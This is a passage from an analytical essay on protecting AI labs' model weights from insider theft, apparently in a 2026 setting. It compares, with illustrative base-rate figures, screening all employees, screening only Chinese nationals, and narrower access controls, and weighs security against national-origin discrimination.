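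The legal basis for the controls was also in serious doubt. Export law governs the transfer of technology, and someone who types a question into a model receives an answer, not the weights or source code. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes applying these laws to mere use as unprecedented. No court settled the matter before the department withdrew the controls, "including deemed export", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But companies now have a reason to record the nationality of everyone who uses their models, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises them to consider doing so. Such records could also make it easier to treat some staff differently.

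### How many innocent people a screen would flag

A screen for thieves will mostly flag innocent people, as will software that looks for distillers' accounts. To use invented numbers, suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom are thieves, and its screen catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag four or five thieves and about 200 innocent people, so only about one in 45 flagged employees would be a thief.

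The harm depends on what the company does next. If it suspends everyone the screen flags, it suspends 200 innocent people. If a second team first examines the flagged employees' download logs, and its check is equally accurate, about four thieves and four innocent people will remain under suspicion. This estimate holds only if the two checks make different mistakes, and an engineer who works at night and often flies to Shanghai may look suspicious in both.

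Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 employees are Chinese nationals. The company could screen everyone, screen only those 2,000, or bar those 2,000 from sensitive work. The results depend on who the thieves are, which the company does not know.

| Measure | If four of the five thieves are Chinese nationals | If one of the five is |
|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone | Catches 4.5 thieves on average; flags 200 innocent people | Catches 4.5; flags 200 |
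| Screen only Chinese nationals | Catches 3.6; flags 40 | Catches 0.9; flags 40 |
| Bar all Chinese nationals | Stops 4; excludes 1,996 innocent people | Stops 1; excludes 1,999 |

The best statistical argument for screening only Chinese nationals is that, if most thieves are Chinese, one in 12 of the people flagged would be a thief, rather than one in 45. But a company could find out that most thieves are Chinese only by screening everyone. If it screened only Chinese nationals, it would catch only Chinese thieves and might conclude that its suspicion had been right.

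Barring all Chinese nationals does badly in both columns. Even under the assumption most favourable to a ban, the company would exclude 499 innocent people for each thief it stopped.

### Nationality or behaviour

The strongest argument for screening by nationality is that China can coerce even researchers who are loyal to the United States. Grassley and Banks cited a 2025 report which found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that those with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable to pressure. An engineer who loves America and dislikes the Communist Party may still hand over a file if officials visit his parents in Wuhan, a threat that an American colleague with no relatives in China does not face.

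China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, adds to the worry. Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited it in June 2026 when they urged the Energy Department to limit Chinese nationals' access to its national laboratories. The department's data showed more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). The senators' GATE Act would restrict access for people from hostile countries. The government has more freedom to make such rules for its own laboratories than a private employer has.

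Barring Chinese nationals only from jobs that let them copy a lab's model weights is easier to defend than barring them from the whole company. A single theft of the weights could do enormous damage, and if only 50 people at a lab can copy them, the narrower ban would put far fewer people out of work.

But nationality is a poor guide to who could be coerced through relatives in China. Someone who became a US citizen last year may have parents in Wuhan, as may a colleague on a visa, but a rule based on nationality would cover only the colleague. To be consistent, a lab would have to ask all its employees about relatives in China. This policy would affect almost entirely people of Chinese origin, many of them Americans, and would invite claims of national-origin discrimination.

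A ban on Chinese nationals would also not address theft by Russia, Persian Gulf states or corporate competitors, all of which the Times found were targeting American AI companies. Chinese intelligence could respond to the ban by approaching more people of other nationalities, as the gym encounter suggests some intelligence service already does.

At a House hearing in June 2026, John Yang of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In a lab, that could mean letting only a few people, whatever their origin, copy the weights, requiring two people to approve a large transfer, and comparing badge records with the location of each laptop. The badge comparison might have exposed Ding while he was in China. These controls also work against an employee under pressure,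 because they don't depend on his motive for copying the files.

Controls that apply to everyone slow all researchers down and subject thousands of honest people to monitoring. They cannot stop someone from memorising an idea and repeating it outside work. They can also single out Chinese employees if the software treats flights to China or messages in Chinese as warning signs. A company can test for this by checking whether its system flags innocent Chinese employees more often than innocent colleagues in the same jobs.

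Companies also need employees to report approaches, as the Google engineer did after the encounter at the gym. An engineer whose parents have been visited by Chinese officials has the most useful information and the most to lose by reporting it. She has strong reason to keep quiet if she expects the security team to take away her access or question her loyalty.
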